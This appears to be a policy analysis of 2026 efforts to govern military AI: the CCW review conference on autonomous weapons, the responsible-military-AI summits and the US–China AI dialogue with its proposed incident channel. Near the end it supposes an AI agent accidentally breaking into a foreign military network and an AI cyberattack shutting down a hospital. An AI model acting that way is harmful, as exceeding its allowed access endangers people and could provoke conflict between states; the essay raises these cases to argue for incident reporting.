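The longest-running talks are about autonomous weapons. They have gone on for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already limit weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons before the treaty's review conference met in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

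Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had already forced officials to cancel several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

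Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November the delegates gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution, approved by a UN General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

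Agreeing to draft an instrument is a real advance for states that had only been discussing the subject. But a country that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028, and armed forces will have two more years to build the weapons. AI companies also update their models every few months, so the models in use in 2028 may be many versions newer than the ones the delegates had in mind.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is defined as autonomous by what it does. Rules based on this definition would cover an AGI that picked targets and fired at them, but not one that planned the campaign or ranked buildings as targets for an officer to approve.

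The drafters could also exclude an AGI by accident. Anews describes autonomous weapons as attacking on the basis of sensor data and "predefined target characteristics", which fits a missile that is programmed to detect the shape of a tank. An AGI might work out that a particular lorry was carrying ammunition without a predefined description of the target. If the treaty's definition required predefined characteristics, the most capable weapons could fall outside it.

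InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block an agreement. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines used such a process in 1997, as did opponents of cluster munitions in 2008. Most countries joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything agreed under the convention, but the countries most able to build an AGI would probably not join it.

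### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which produce voluntary principles. These principles cover all military AI, including systems that advise commanders, so they would apply to an AGI in far more of its possible roles than a treaty on autonomous weapons would, but they require much less of states. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China supported. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

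Broad coverage may partly explain the falling support. A state can more easily promise restraint with one kind of weapon than with a technology it expects to use in every headquarters. The summits can still help countries with little expertise write their own rules, but they put little pressure on the two leading AI powers.

### The US–China dialogue

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have begun their own talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States. After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence"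 where the Chinese government writes "AI".

That difference could lead to a serious misunderstanding in later talks. If American negotiators offered limits on "super intelligence", they would mean all AI, but their Chinese counterparts might reasonably think they meant machines far beyond human ability. A written definition would take little effort and would prevent this.

Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. These talks suit a general system better than any other current talks because they cover the models themselves, whether or not they are used in weapons. But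 they set no limits on what either country may build or do.

Economic officials lead the AI talks between the United States and China. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the heads of the two delegations and gives 27 November as the date of the next round. These officials can discuss how companies test models, but they would need generals to take part to settle which military decisions a machine may make.

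The incident channel is the most concrete part of the plan, but many details are missing. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA she thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

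A warning of this kind could prevent a war. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, Beijing would have to decide whether it was under attack, and a prompt message from Washington would be useful evidence that it was not. The message would be more believable if the channel had already carried honest reports of smaller accidents. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the receiving side would want technical details it could check, which the sender might consider secret.

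Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to share with each other. Without a federal reporting requirement, Washington might first hear from Beijing about a break-in by an American AI agent.
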